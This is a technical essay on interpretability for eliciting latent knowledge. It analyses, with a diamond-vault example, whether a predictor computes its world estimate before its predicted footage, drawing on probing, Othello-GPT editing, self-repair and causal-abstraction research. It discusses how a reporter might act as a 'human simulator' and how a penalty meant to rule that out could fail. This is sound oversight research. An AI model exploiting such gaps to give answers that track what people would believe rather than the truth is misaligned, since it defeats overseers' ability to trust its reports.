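Dependence, readability and settling all compare two quantities. In the small worked examples, the world estimate and the predicted observation were each a single number, but a trained model may not represent them separately. People can call two quantities entangled because they share directions in the activations, because they are correlated in the data, or because one is a function of the other. Only the last makes it hard to say what an order between the two would mean.

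### Shared directions

Suppose the residual stream at some site is

h = w × a + o × b

where w (the diamond is gone) and o (the footage will show an empty pedestal) are 0 or 1 as before, and a and b are directions of length 1. Reading along a direction means taking the dot product with it. If a and b are perpendicular, reading along a gives w. If they overlap, with a · b = 0.3, then

reading along a gives w + 0.3o

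reading along a − 0.3b gives (1 − 0.09)w + (0.3 − 0.3)o = 0.91w

So a probe that allows for the overlap recovers w exactly after dividing by 0.91. For an overlap of c, this correction multiplies the ratio of signal to random noise by √(1 − c²), which is 0.95 when c is 0.3 and 0.44 when c is 0.9. Noise therefore makes nearly parallel directions hard to separate in practice, even though they are separable in principle.

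An uncorrected probe can misrepresent the order in which the model computes w and o. If a layer has written o but not yet w, reading along a gives 0.3o. Footage of an empty pedestal usually means that the diamond is gone, so o correlates with w, and the result would look like a weak early reading of w.

Features must overlap when a model stores more of them than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Overlap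 between features does little harm if they rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of interference.

With more features than dimensions, no linear probe can cancel all the interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give an example with three directions in a plane, each at 120° to the others. Reading along the first gives

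f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃

No direction in the plane is perpendicular to the directions of both f₂ and f₃, so a reading along any direction picks up at least one of them. If the features are never negative and only one is active, setting negative readings to zero recovers it exactly. But if all three are equally active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active, so no probe of any kind can tell the two cases apart.

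Interference from unrelated features is probably a smaller problem in a wide model. Shi and colleagues give a bound implying that the average squared overlap between d features in m dimensions is at least (d − m) / (m(d − 1)). With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap could be as small as 0.015. If 100 other features were active at strength 1 and their interference varied in sign, they would typically shift a reading by about 0.15.

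Superposition can hide a quantity from a linear probe. For example, two independent features, each present in 5% of inputs, can be stored in a single dimension as opposite directions. A probe that sets negative values to zero then recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear probe recovers 50%. The world estimate may therefore be present at a layer even if a linear probe fails to find it there.

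### Shared neurons and shared layers

Networks can overlap computations as well as stored features. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, so each neuron contributes to several functions. Researchers have disputed whether training produces this. A toy network from 2025 seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the network's advantage over simple baselines to the set-up, which mixed different inputs into the target outputs. Without that mixing, the network did no better than the baselines.

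*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then used a loss based on the fourth power of each error instead of the square, so that large errors counted for more, and argued that the resulting network does compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe each function as using five to seven of the network's 50 neurons, and each neuron as serving ten to twelve functions. This result came from examining the weights in detail. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer with far fewer dimensions than features could be using any of several mechanisms, so counting dimensions isn't enough to identify computation in superposition.

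If the vault's predictor worked this way, the same neurons might help compute both w and o. In that case, dividing the computation graph into single neurons wouldn't separate the steps that compute w from those that compute o. The two results could still be distinct, since each function in the toy network had its own pattern of neurons.

A feature may also not belong to a single layer. Since additions to the residual stream persist, probes can find the same feature at many layers. Shi and colleagues discuss experiments in which features had substantial strength in most layers and their directions drifted from one layer to the next. The experiments don't show whether several layers built such a feature together or one early layer formed it and later ones amplified it.

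Cross-layer transcoders are interpretable replacements for a model's MLPs. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that in transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, features that didn't resemble any single neuron generally directed more than 80% of their output, measured by the size of the vectors they write, to layers above the one they read. But researchers train the transcoders separately to imitate the MLPs, so their arrangement of features may differ from the model's own.

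### Correlation in the data

Two quantities can be correlated in the data regardless of how the network stores them. Suppose that out of 1,000 episodes, 900 have no theft, 95 have a theft in plain view and 5 have a theft behind a flawless screen. In 995 of them, the footage correctly shows whether the diamond is there. A probe trained to detect missing diamonds could instead be detecting empty pedestals in the footage and still be right 99.5% of the time.

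This correlation gives no information about the network, which might store the two quantities in perpendicular directions or compute them in different layers. It only makes the quantities hard to tell apart without labelled episodes in which they differ, and the vault's developers have no such episodes.

A network might merge the world estimate and the predicted observation if they are correlated. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether transformers keep different parts of the world separate. They trained small transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 242.

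When the processes were independent, the activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with a perpendicular subspace for each process. Wider models, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. In another experiment, the processes depended on one another in a way that separate estimates couldn't capture. The models still began with separate estimates, which made their predictions worse, and only gradually used more dimensions.

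In the vault example, separate estimates of whether the diamond is gone and whether the camera is rigged omit any correlation between the two, such as the one concealed thefts create. Suppose the predictor assigns a 50% probability to the diamond being gone and a 50% probability to someone having rigged the camera to show it on its pedestal. If thieves always rig the camera and nobody else does, the footage will never show an empty pedestal. If the two events are independent, it will show one in 25% of cases. Both estimates are 50% either way, so a predictor that stored only those couldn't distinguish the two situations.

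These results are still somewhat encouraging for a reporter, because they suggest that training tends to separate the diamond from the camera. But the footage depends on both, so the predicted footage might have no subspace of its own even if the diamond and the camera had perpendicular subspaces.

### Beliefs that determine the forecast

Suppose the vault can be in three states. The diamond may be safe, visibly stolen, or stolen with the camera tampered with so that it still shows the diamond. If the predictor's beliefs in these states are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), then

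chance of a diamond image = 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.9

The predicted observation is a weighted sum of the three beliefs, so adding two outputs of a linear probe for the beliefs gives a linear probe for the predicted observation. At any site where the beliefs that make up the world estimate are linearly readable, the predicted observation is therefore linearly readable too.

The reverse doesn't hold, because different beliefs can give the same forecast.

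| Beliefs (safe, visibly stolen, stolen with tampering) | Chance of a diamond image | Chance that the diamond is in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An honest reporter would say that the diamond is probably there in the first case and probably gone in the second. A 0.9 probability of observing the diamond implies a 0.1 probability of a visible theft, but it doesn't determine how the remaining 0.9 is divided between a safe diamond and a hidden theft. The world estimate therefore contains strictly more information than the predicted observation.

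This limits what we can infer from the order in which variables become readable. With an exact linear readout, the chance of a diamond image can first become readable at the same layer as the full set of beliefs or an earlier one, but not a later one.

The diamond's position is only part of the world estimate, though, and a model could estimate it before predicting the observation. The chance that the diamond is in the vault doesn't determine the chance of a diamond image, which also depends on the camera. A model could work out where the diamond is by layer 12 and whether the camera is working by layer 20, and the image probability might become readable only at layer 20. So the order the penalty assumes is possible if "world estimate" means the answer to one question, but not if it means everything that affects the footage.

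The form of the prediction also matters, because a language model's output scores pass through softmax and so must be something like log probabilities. Log probabilities are not linear in the beliefs. Averaging beliefs that give an image a probability of 0.9 with beliefs that give it 0.1 produces a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. A model that starts from beliefs therefore needs a nonlinear step to produce its output. The beliefs could come first and the log probabilities later, even though the plain probabilities are readable from the start.

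### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent beliefs of this kind. They trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and each change emits a token. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens can keep track of the hidden state with Bayes's rule. Let η be the observer's current beliefs, written as a row, and let T(x) be a matrix of the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. After seeing x, the beliefs become

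η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

For example, if the vault's state stays the same and the next image shows the diamond, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) becomes (0.7, 0, 0.2) / 0.9, or about (0.78, 0, 0.22).

One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states. The beliefs that follow all possible token sequences form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the model's 64-dimensional final residual stream. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the shape disappeared, so the probe hadn't imposed it. But in Mess3 the beliefs and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so this experiment can't show which of them the model represents.

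The two can be distinguished in another process, RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues' probe couldn't recover the beliefs well from any single layer, including the last, but it could from the concatenated activations of all layers. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model's activations therefore encoded distinctions between beliefs that don't affect the next-token prediction.

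A probe with more input features tends to fit better, which may explain part of the improvement from joining the layers. Even so, a world estimate spread over several layers can't be assigned a single layer to compare with the prediction's, and a head attached to one layer would miss part of the estimate.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and examined the residual stream between attention and the MLP. They found a fractal there, but it differed from the belief geometry, which appeared only after the MLP.

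Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, with less weight on distant ones, as if each token shifted the initial beliefs independently of the others. Bayes's rule doesn't add these shifts. Suppose each of three independent clues would, on its own, raise the chance of a theft from 10% to 50%. Adding the three increases to the initial 10% gives 130%, while Bayes's rule gives about 99%. So attention produces a rough world estimate, which the MLP corrects. In Mess3, correcting the beliefs also corrects the next-token probabilities at the same time.

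Larger models represent belief states even when they were not trained on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs from the last 5,000 positions, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did, so these models seem to represent more than their next-token predictions.

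The scores probably overstate how well the models represent beliefs. When Balcells and colleagues used sequences in which each token was independent or depended only on the one before, the probes scored surprisingly well for three of the four processes they show in detail. They had also chosen processes that the models could predict well. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the main result, even though it was a serious risk in Qwen3.5-9B, where each probe had 4,096 inputs and only 1,000 training positions. Probes trained on shuffled beliefs did very badly on held-out positions.

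Beliefs usually became readable in early to middle layers and stayed readable after that. Next-token probabilities and their logarithms were about as readable, and sometimes more so. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the models compute the log probabilities from the beliefs. They argue that for many of these processes the models couldn't do the reverse, because the log probabilities don't contain enough information to determine the beliefs. But a model might instead compute each separately from the tokens. Their editing experiments are better evidence that the log probabilities depend on the beliefs, because editing the beliefs usually changed the log probabilities in later layers.

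For ordinary text, the evidence is limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, the shapes in which beliefs lie. Prediction and intervention tests both supported a belief interpretation for only one group. Features that each cover a different part of some context can form the same shape without representing any mixture of beliefs.

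A change to training might gather a scattered world estimate into one place. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), the transformer learns to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In theory, this pushes each state towards a compact summary of the past information that helps predict the future. A reporter could then read the world estimate from that state, but it could also read the predicted next observation there, since the summary determines it.

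The world estimate may also include people's beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange information, and argues that each agent's beliefs are a component of the beliefs about the whole system. A predictor that models a guard watching the vault's screens might therefore represent the guard's beliefs as part of its world estimate. A human simulator could then base its answer on those beliefs without reading the predicted footage, much as it could use the camera tampering in Christiano and colleagues' counterexample.

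### An order of information

Quantity A is finer than quantity B if A determines B but B doesn't determine A. In this sense, the three beliefs are finer than the chance of a diamond image. The definition doesn't involve layers, so it applies even if a model computes both quantities in one step or computes the chance of a diamond image first.

The two small networks from the discussion of dependence, for example, compute w and o in opposite orders. In both, the complete world estimate, which is w together with the state of the camera, is finer than o because it determines o but o doesn't determine it. By itself, w is neither finer nor coarser than o, because the camera may be showing the reverse of the truth.

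The length of time the prediction covers also matters. Suppose the tampering has a 10% chance of failing each hour, and once it fails, the camera shows an empty pedestal.

| Beliefs | Chance of a diamond image now | Chance in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.88 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.83 |

The two forecasts now differ, and anyone who knows the failure rate can calculate the chance of tampering, which is (0.9 − 0.88) / 0.1 = 0.2 in the first case and (0.9 − 0.83) / 0.1 = 0.7 in the second. The two image probabilities together determine the beliefs, so the beliefs are no longer finer than the forecast. They are still finer than what a person would learn from one predicted video that shows the diamond throughout, because that video is compatible with both sets of beliefs.

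If the tampering never fails, the beliefs still contain distinctions that are missing from any forecast of the footage, however long. But the model may then not represent the theft, because the theory that Shai and colleagues tested predicts belief states only for distinctions that affect future tokens. A predictor might still represent a perfectly hidden theft if it learned to represent tampering from cases where the tampering eventually showed. If it didn't, its activations would contain nothing more detailed than a forecast of the footage for a reporter to read.

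## Order as the direction of causal effect

Two quantities can both be readable at every layer even though the network computes one from the other. An intervention can reveal which way the dependence runs. Suppose researchers change a predictor's estimate w that the diamond is gone, at layer l, and let the remaining layers run. If the predicted observation o then changes at some later layer k, the network uses w to compute o. They then make the reverse edit and measure w:

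effect(w → o) = average of |o(k) after editing w(l) − o(k) without the edit|

effect(o → w) = average of |w(k) after editing o(l) − w(k) without the edit|

The world estimate comes before the predicted observation in causal-effect order if editing w changes o but editing o leaves w unchanged.

| Does editing w change o? | Does editing o change w? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The network computes o from w, as the penalty assumes |
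| No | Yes | The network computes w from o |
| Yes | Yes | Each contributes to the other, so neither comes first |
| No | No | The network computes them separately, or something hid the effect |

The direction of causal effect is clear in the small networks from the discussion of dependence. In network A, changing w after layer 1 changes o, but changing o after layer 2 does not change w. In network B, the effect runs from o to w instead. If network B's second layer computed w directly from the inputs, changing either variable would not affect the other.

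In the example where each layer added a tenth of each estimate's error to the other, raising either estimate by 1 shifts the other by 0.1 after one layer and by 0.13 after two. The effects are equal in both directions, so neither estimate comes first in causal order, even though the world estimate settled six layers earlier at a tolerance of 0.1.

Researchers would also have to include episodes with a working camera to see the effect of an edit to w on the predicted footage. When a flawless screen is in front of the camera, the footage shows the diamond whether or not it is there, so even a predictor that always computes the footage from the state of the world would predict the same footage after the edit.

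Overlapping directions can produce a false effect. If w and o lie along directions a and b with an overlap of 0.3, adding 1 unit along a immediately raises the reading along b by 0.3, before any layer has computed anything. Editing along a − 0.3b, which is perpendicular to b, avoids this.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token identified the square of one move, and the input didn't show which discs had flipped. The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

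Here the board plays the part of the world estimate and the next move is the predicted observation. Nonlinear probes could read the contents of a square from the seventh layer with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited it as follows:

1. Give the model part of a game and choose one square to change.
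2. At the latest token, adjust the activation after layer 4 until the probe reads the changed board.
3. Run the next layer, adjust its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. If the changed board allows N legal moves, compare them with the model's top N predictions, and count every missing move and every wrong one as an error.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports a simpler edit. Linear probes had failed to distinguish black discs from white ones, but by layer 4 they could identify which discs belonged to the player about to move with about 99% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at every layer.

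| Change to the represented board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear edit, board reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear edit, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear edit, flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear edit, remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Linear edit, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

This is strong evidence that the represented board affects the predicted moves. The unreachable boards are especially useful because the model can't have seen a game that led to one.

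The last row also shows that causal effect and readability can give different orders. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues could often read the full set of legal moves from an earlier layer than the full board, even when they required only 90% of the board or only the squares that made each move legal. The moves therefore often came first by readability, but editing the board still changed the final moves almost perfectly.

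Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several circuits for the same task. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rule that checks whether a square is empty and what surrounds it may be enough. The model might use such rules for a quick first answer, then correct it using the board in later layers. It might even rely on many local rules throughout, each reading a few squares. The edits don't rule this out, because they changed one square at a time, and every local rule that reads that square would respond. They show that the model uses its information about individual squares, but not that it uses the board as a whole.

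Later work gives stronger evidence that Othello models represent the board than that they use this representation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found through probing that they learned similar board features. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a review, describes follow-up experiments in which deeper models developed the board representation and used it in their middle layers, while shallow models did not use it. So a model may represent the world without using that representation to make predictions.

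The closest evidence from larger language models is from Balcells and colleagues, who edited belief states in 2026. Their edits usually changed the log probabilities in later layers, but the beliefs were about simple artificial processes rather than a world described in a text.

The Othello experiments edited the model's representation of the board and measured the effect on its moves, but they didn't test the reverse. To do that, researchers would have to push a middle layer towards a different draft move and see whether the board reading changed in the layers above. The edits also covered many layers at once, up to the last, so they don't show where the model turns the board into moves. The game also has no equivalent of a tampered camera, since anyone who knows the moves played so far can work out the board.

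### Draft predictions that later layers read

There is good evidence that a predicted observation can be an input to later computation. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which respond to different features of the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's score.

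For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

Three results support this account. In 84.7% of cases across the vocabulary, a token that the head attended to was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except copy suppression, they kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. Of the cases they sampled from the 5% of text where the head mattered most, 80% were copy suppression.

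A reporter that reads a draft from the stream may therefore get a prediction that a later layer is about to lower.

But the effect seems to be almost entirely on the output. Most of the head's influence on prediction error reached the final scores without passing through any later component. Up to half of the remainder passed through a head in the last layer that also suppresses copying. That is, an early version of o affects a later one. McDougall and colleagues didn't measure a world estimate, and with only one layer left, it would have little chance to change. Their result therefore isn't evidence that a transformer, like network B, computes the state of the world from its predictions.

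GPT-2 Medium also has heads like this one, and Pythia models show a weaker form of the behaviour. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces it. Removing the head's direct effect makes GPT-2 Small underconfident instead of overconfident, so the head may keep early guesses from becoming too certain.

### When later layers undo the edit

An edit may have no visible effect even if the network normally depends on what the researchers changed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a toy model of this, called self-repair. Let u be 1 if the diamond is gone. The network makes a first estimate x = u, and a later layer computes

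y = x + f(x, u), where f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

In a normal run, f adds nothing and y comes entirely from x. But if researchers set x to 0 when the diamond is gone, f adds the missing 1.

| Is the diamond gone (u)? | Edit | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (1) | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes (1) | Set x to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No (0) | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No (0) | Set x to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

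Inserting a theft into x changes y, so y depends on x. At least in this toy network, researchers who tried only deletions would wrongly conclude that it doesn't, because deleting the theft from x leaves y unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. Later components usually made up for only part of the removed head's effect, though the amount varied a lot between prompts and they sometimes overcorrected.

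Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair. Suppose early heads raise a name's score by 5 and a suppressing head then lowers it by 2. Without the early heads there is nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. McDougall and colleagues found that two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in a task where GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Other heads, which had contributed little before the removal, started copying the name.

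Corrections also happen in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show this pattern.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer was responding to another by multiplying the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer opposed larger contributions more strongly. It removed roughly as much as the first layer had added along some of the main directions in that contribution, and added about half as much again along others. An edit could therefore nearly vanish or grow by about half within a single layer, depending on its direction.

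Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer produces several candidate features and the next, which has more context, discards the wrong ones. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, a probe on a single layer may detect a feature that the next layer discards.

Li and colleagues found something similar in Othello-GPT. In one example, the model restored a flipped disc to its original colour in the next layer, but stopped doing so once they repeated the edit in later layers. They therefore edited every layer from the fourth upwards.

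Self-repair is a particular problem for causal-effect order because the definition requires one of the two edits to have no effect. If editing w changes o, researchers can be fairly confident that o depends on w in some way. A null result is much weaker evidence, since later layers may have restored w after researchers edited o. Researchers can prevent this by holding the later components at their original values, but that also blocks any real influence that passes through those components, so it helps only if researchers know which ones do the repairing. Repeating an edit at every layer has a similar drawback, because it overwrites whatever the model would have computed there.

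### Edits outside the normal range

Researchers may have to make very large edits to overcome corrections. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier researchers had to raise some features to as much as ten times their largest observed value to steer a model. An activation that far from normal may push the network into behaviour it never shows on real inputs. The resulting change in o would show how the network responds to such an activation, which may differ from how it normally computes o.

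The usual remedy is an interchange intervention, which replaces a quantity with the value it takes on another real input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses it as part of a causal account of what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. In the vault example, researchers could take the value of w from an episode where a robber carries the diamond away in plain view and insert it into an episode where nobody enters. If the predicted footage changes to an empty pedestal, the predictor probably uses w to compute the footage.

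Each value is then normal by itself, but the model may never have encountered the combination of a missing diamond and no robber. Othello-GPT handled its unreachable boards very well, so unusual combinations don't always cause problems.

In an open theft, w and o change together, so copying the whole activation would replace both. To copy w alone, researchers first need to know which part of the activation represents it. But the episodes that would best separate w from o are the concealed thefts that nobody can label.

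### A mapping for any algorithm

Finding "the part that is w" requires a mapping between activations and the variables researchers have in mind. If the mapping is allowed to be complicated enough, the direction of causal effect means little.

The apparent direction of causal effect can depend on which variables someone uses to describe a network. In Network A, the residual stream after layer 1 contains the three inputs and w. Someone could describe the pair (w, x₃) as (o, x₃) without losing information, because w = o XOR x₃. In this description, changing o while holding x₃ fixed means changing w, so o seems to affect w even though the network computes o from w. Geiger and colleagues use a very similar example to show that the same system can have more than one set of causal variables.

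Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result. They allow any reversible function that redescribes the activations of a layer. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if, after researchers exchange parts of the redescribed activations between inputs, its output always matches what the algorithm would give after the corresponding exchange. Under five assumptions, every algorithm passes this test in every network:

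- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in their required order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Roughly, the mapping can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that lead to the required output, so the network need not do any of the algorithm's intermediate steps. The assumption about order does little to prevent this, because a network with enough layers has room both for an algorithm that computes w before o and for one that computes a draft of o before w.

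This problem also occurs in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which the model reads a sentence about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, Pythia models with random weights appeared to implement an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy, although they couldn't do the task at all.

In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear mappings found the intermediate results much more easily in the first layer than in the third. Nonlinear mappings found them almost equally well in every layer, so where the computation appeared to happen depended on the type of mapping.

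One reply is to allow only linear mappings. That excludes the false description of network A, where a linear probe can't read o until layer 2. Linear mappings also did better in the language-model experiment, where their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability as training progressed. But linear mappings, like linear probes, miss features that are encoded nonlinearly, so Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction only when there is reason to believe the features are linear.

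*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable researchers hoped to find. More flexible mappings made this more likely. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject could seem to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

This objection applies less to the Othello results than it might seem to. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their probes to read the board, and only afterwards checked which moves the edited model predicted. Sutter and colleagues instead trained their mappings on the outputs that the edits were supposed to produce, so a flexible mapping could learn the task.

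Testing a mapping on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. A mapping that had found something the model uses should have kept working. Geiger and colleagues also argue that which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. For the vault, researchers could fit a mapping on thefts where the robber covers the lens and test it on thefts where the robber turns the camera to the wall. Success would make it more likely that they had found w. But a person can see both kinds of tampering, and the mapping could still fail on tampering that a person can't see.

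## Order across token positions, where predicted observations become inputs

Within one pass through a transformer, each layer can affect only the layers above it. When the model generates a video token by token, the last layers of one pass also affect the first layers of the next, because each generated token becomes part of the input. The predictor then computes its next world estimate from an observation it has just predicted, which reverses the order that the downstream-variable penalty assumes.

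### A three-frame video

In this example, a plain decoder, meaning a transformer that only predicts the next token, represents each frame as one token. Given the earlier footage and the planned actions, it assigns a 70% chance to the diamond being safe, 10% to a robber taking it in plain view, and 20% to a robber taking it behind a screen that shows the diamond on its pedestal. Any theft is over before frame 1. A screen has a 50% chance of tearing before frame 2 and, if it is still whole, a 50% chance of tearing before frame 3. A torn screen reveals the empty pedestal.

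One run might go like this:

| Step | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World estimate | Earlier footage and actions | 30% chance that the diamond is gone |
| Frame 1 | The 30% estimate and a random draw | Diamond on its pedestal |
| World estimate | Earlier footage, actions and frame 1 | 22% chance that it is gone |
| Frame 2 | The 22% estimate and a random draw | A torn screen |
| World estimate | Earlier footage, actions, frames 1 and 2 | Certain that it is gone |
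| Frame 3 | The certain estimate and a random draw | An empty pedestal |

The table assumes that the world estimate comes first within each pass, as the penalty requires, but the predictor still needs frame 2 before it can reach its final estimate. It had only a one in nine chance of drawing a torn screen in that frame, and doing so raised its estimated probability of a theft from 22% to 100%. The predictor therefore infers the theft from the torn screen, although in the vault the theft causes the torn screen.

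Each world estimate may also depend on the previous one through attention, bypassing the frame between them. The sites still have a partial order if sampled tokens count as links, but world estimates and frames alternate in that order.

In models that predict a frame patch by patch, the same reversal can happen within a frame. If the top of frame 2 shows a tear, the model predicts the patches below it with the tear as part of its input.

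The reversal happens only during generation. When the predictor is trained on recorded footage, it receives the real frames as input regardless of what it predicted, so its predictions don't affect its later estimates of the world. A reporter trained on recordings therefore reads estimates based on real evidence. But when it judges a plan, it reads estimates based partly on frames the predictor sampled.

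### Recomputing from noise

In the noise form of the penalty, the reporter receives the random numbers behind the predictor's draws and pays for the computation it does with them. Christiano and colleagues designed this for a predictor that draws a hidden state, z. A plain decoder draws only tokens, so the formula for z becomes one for frames:

oₜ = g(εₜ, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, earlier footage, actions)

Here oₜ is frame t, εₜ is the random number used to draw it, and g is a complete pass through the model followed by the draw.

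Suppose each pass takes 10 units of computation and the world estimate is ready after 6. The reporter can then reach the three world estimates after 6, 16 and 26 units, and the three frames after 10, 20 and 30. To reach the last world estimate, it has to regenerate the first two frames, which are most of what a human simulator needs. The direct translator uses only 4 fewer units than the human simulator, because it stops before frame 3. For a video of 100 frames, the direct translator would use 996 units and the human simulator 1,000, so a slightly harder translation could easily cancel the difference.

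The predictor that Christiano and colleagues had in mind samples z before it produces any footage. In the vault, one part of z might determine whether the robber takes the diamond, and another whether the screen tears. The reporter can recompute the part about the theft from its noise and answer without generating a frame, and the computation this takes doesn't grow with the length of the video. The decoder also produces the later footage one piece at a time, so early frames still affect later ones, but the model has already sampled the state of the world.

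Training may not put the theft into z, though. A decoder that takes its own earlier frames as input can keep the video consistent without information from z. If it draws a torn screen, it can infer from that frame that the pedestal should be empty. The training loss also penalizes any information in z that comes from the later footage and wasn't in the forecast. The model may therefore do just as well by leaving the theft out of z, and the reporter would then face the same problem as with a plain decoder.

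### A sampled fact and a spread of belief

The two designs also give the reporter different information. The hidden state z describes a single world, in which the robber either stole the diamond or didn't. Before frame 1, the plain decoder's activations depend only on its input, so they are identical on every run. They can represent a 30% chance of theft, but not whether a theft occurred, and they can't distinguish a run that will show a torn screen from one that won't.

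If both predictors generate 1,000 videos for the same plan, they produce the same mixture of footage on average, but only the predictor with a hidden state generates each video from a sampled world.

| World drawn by the hidden-state predictor | Videos | What the footage shows | Answer from z | Answer from the plain decoder after frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 700 | Diamond throughout | Safe | 7% chance that it is gone |
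| Theft in plain view | 100 | Empty pedestal throughout | Gone | Gone |
| Theft behind a screen that tears | 150 | Diamond, then an empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| Theft behind a screen that holds | 50 | Diamond throughout | Gone | 7% chance that it is gone |

The diamond appears in every frame of 750 videos, but in 50 of them it is actually gone. A direct translator that reads z will pick out those 50. A direct translator on the plain decoder will give the same answer for all 750, a one in fifteen chance that the diamond is gone. That answer is honest because nothing in the decoder determines whether any particular video involves a theft.

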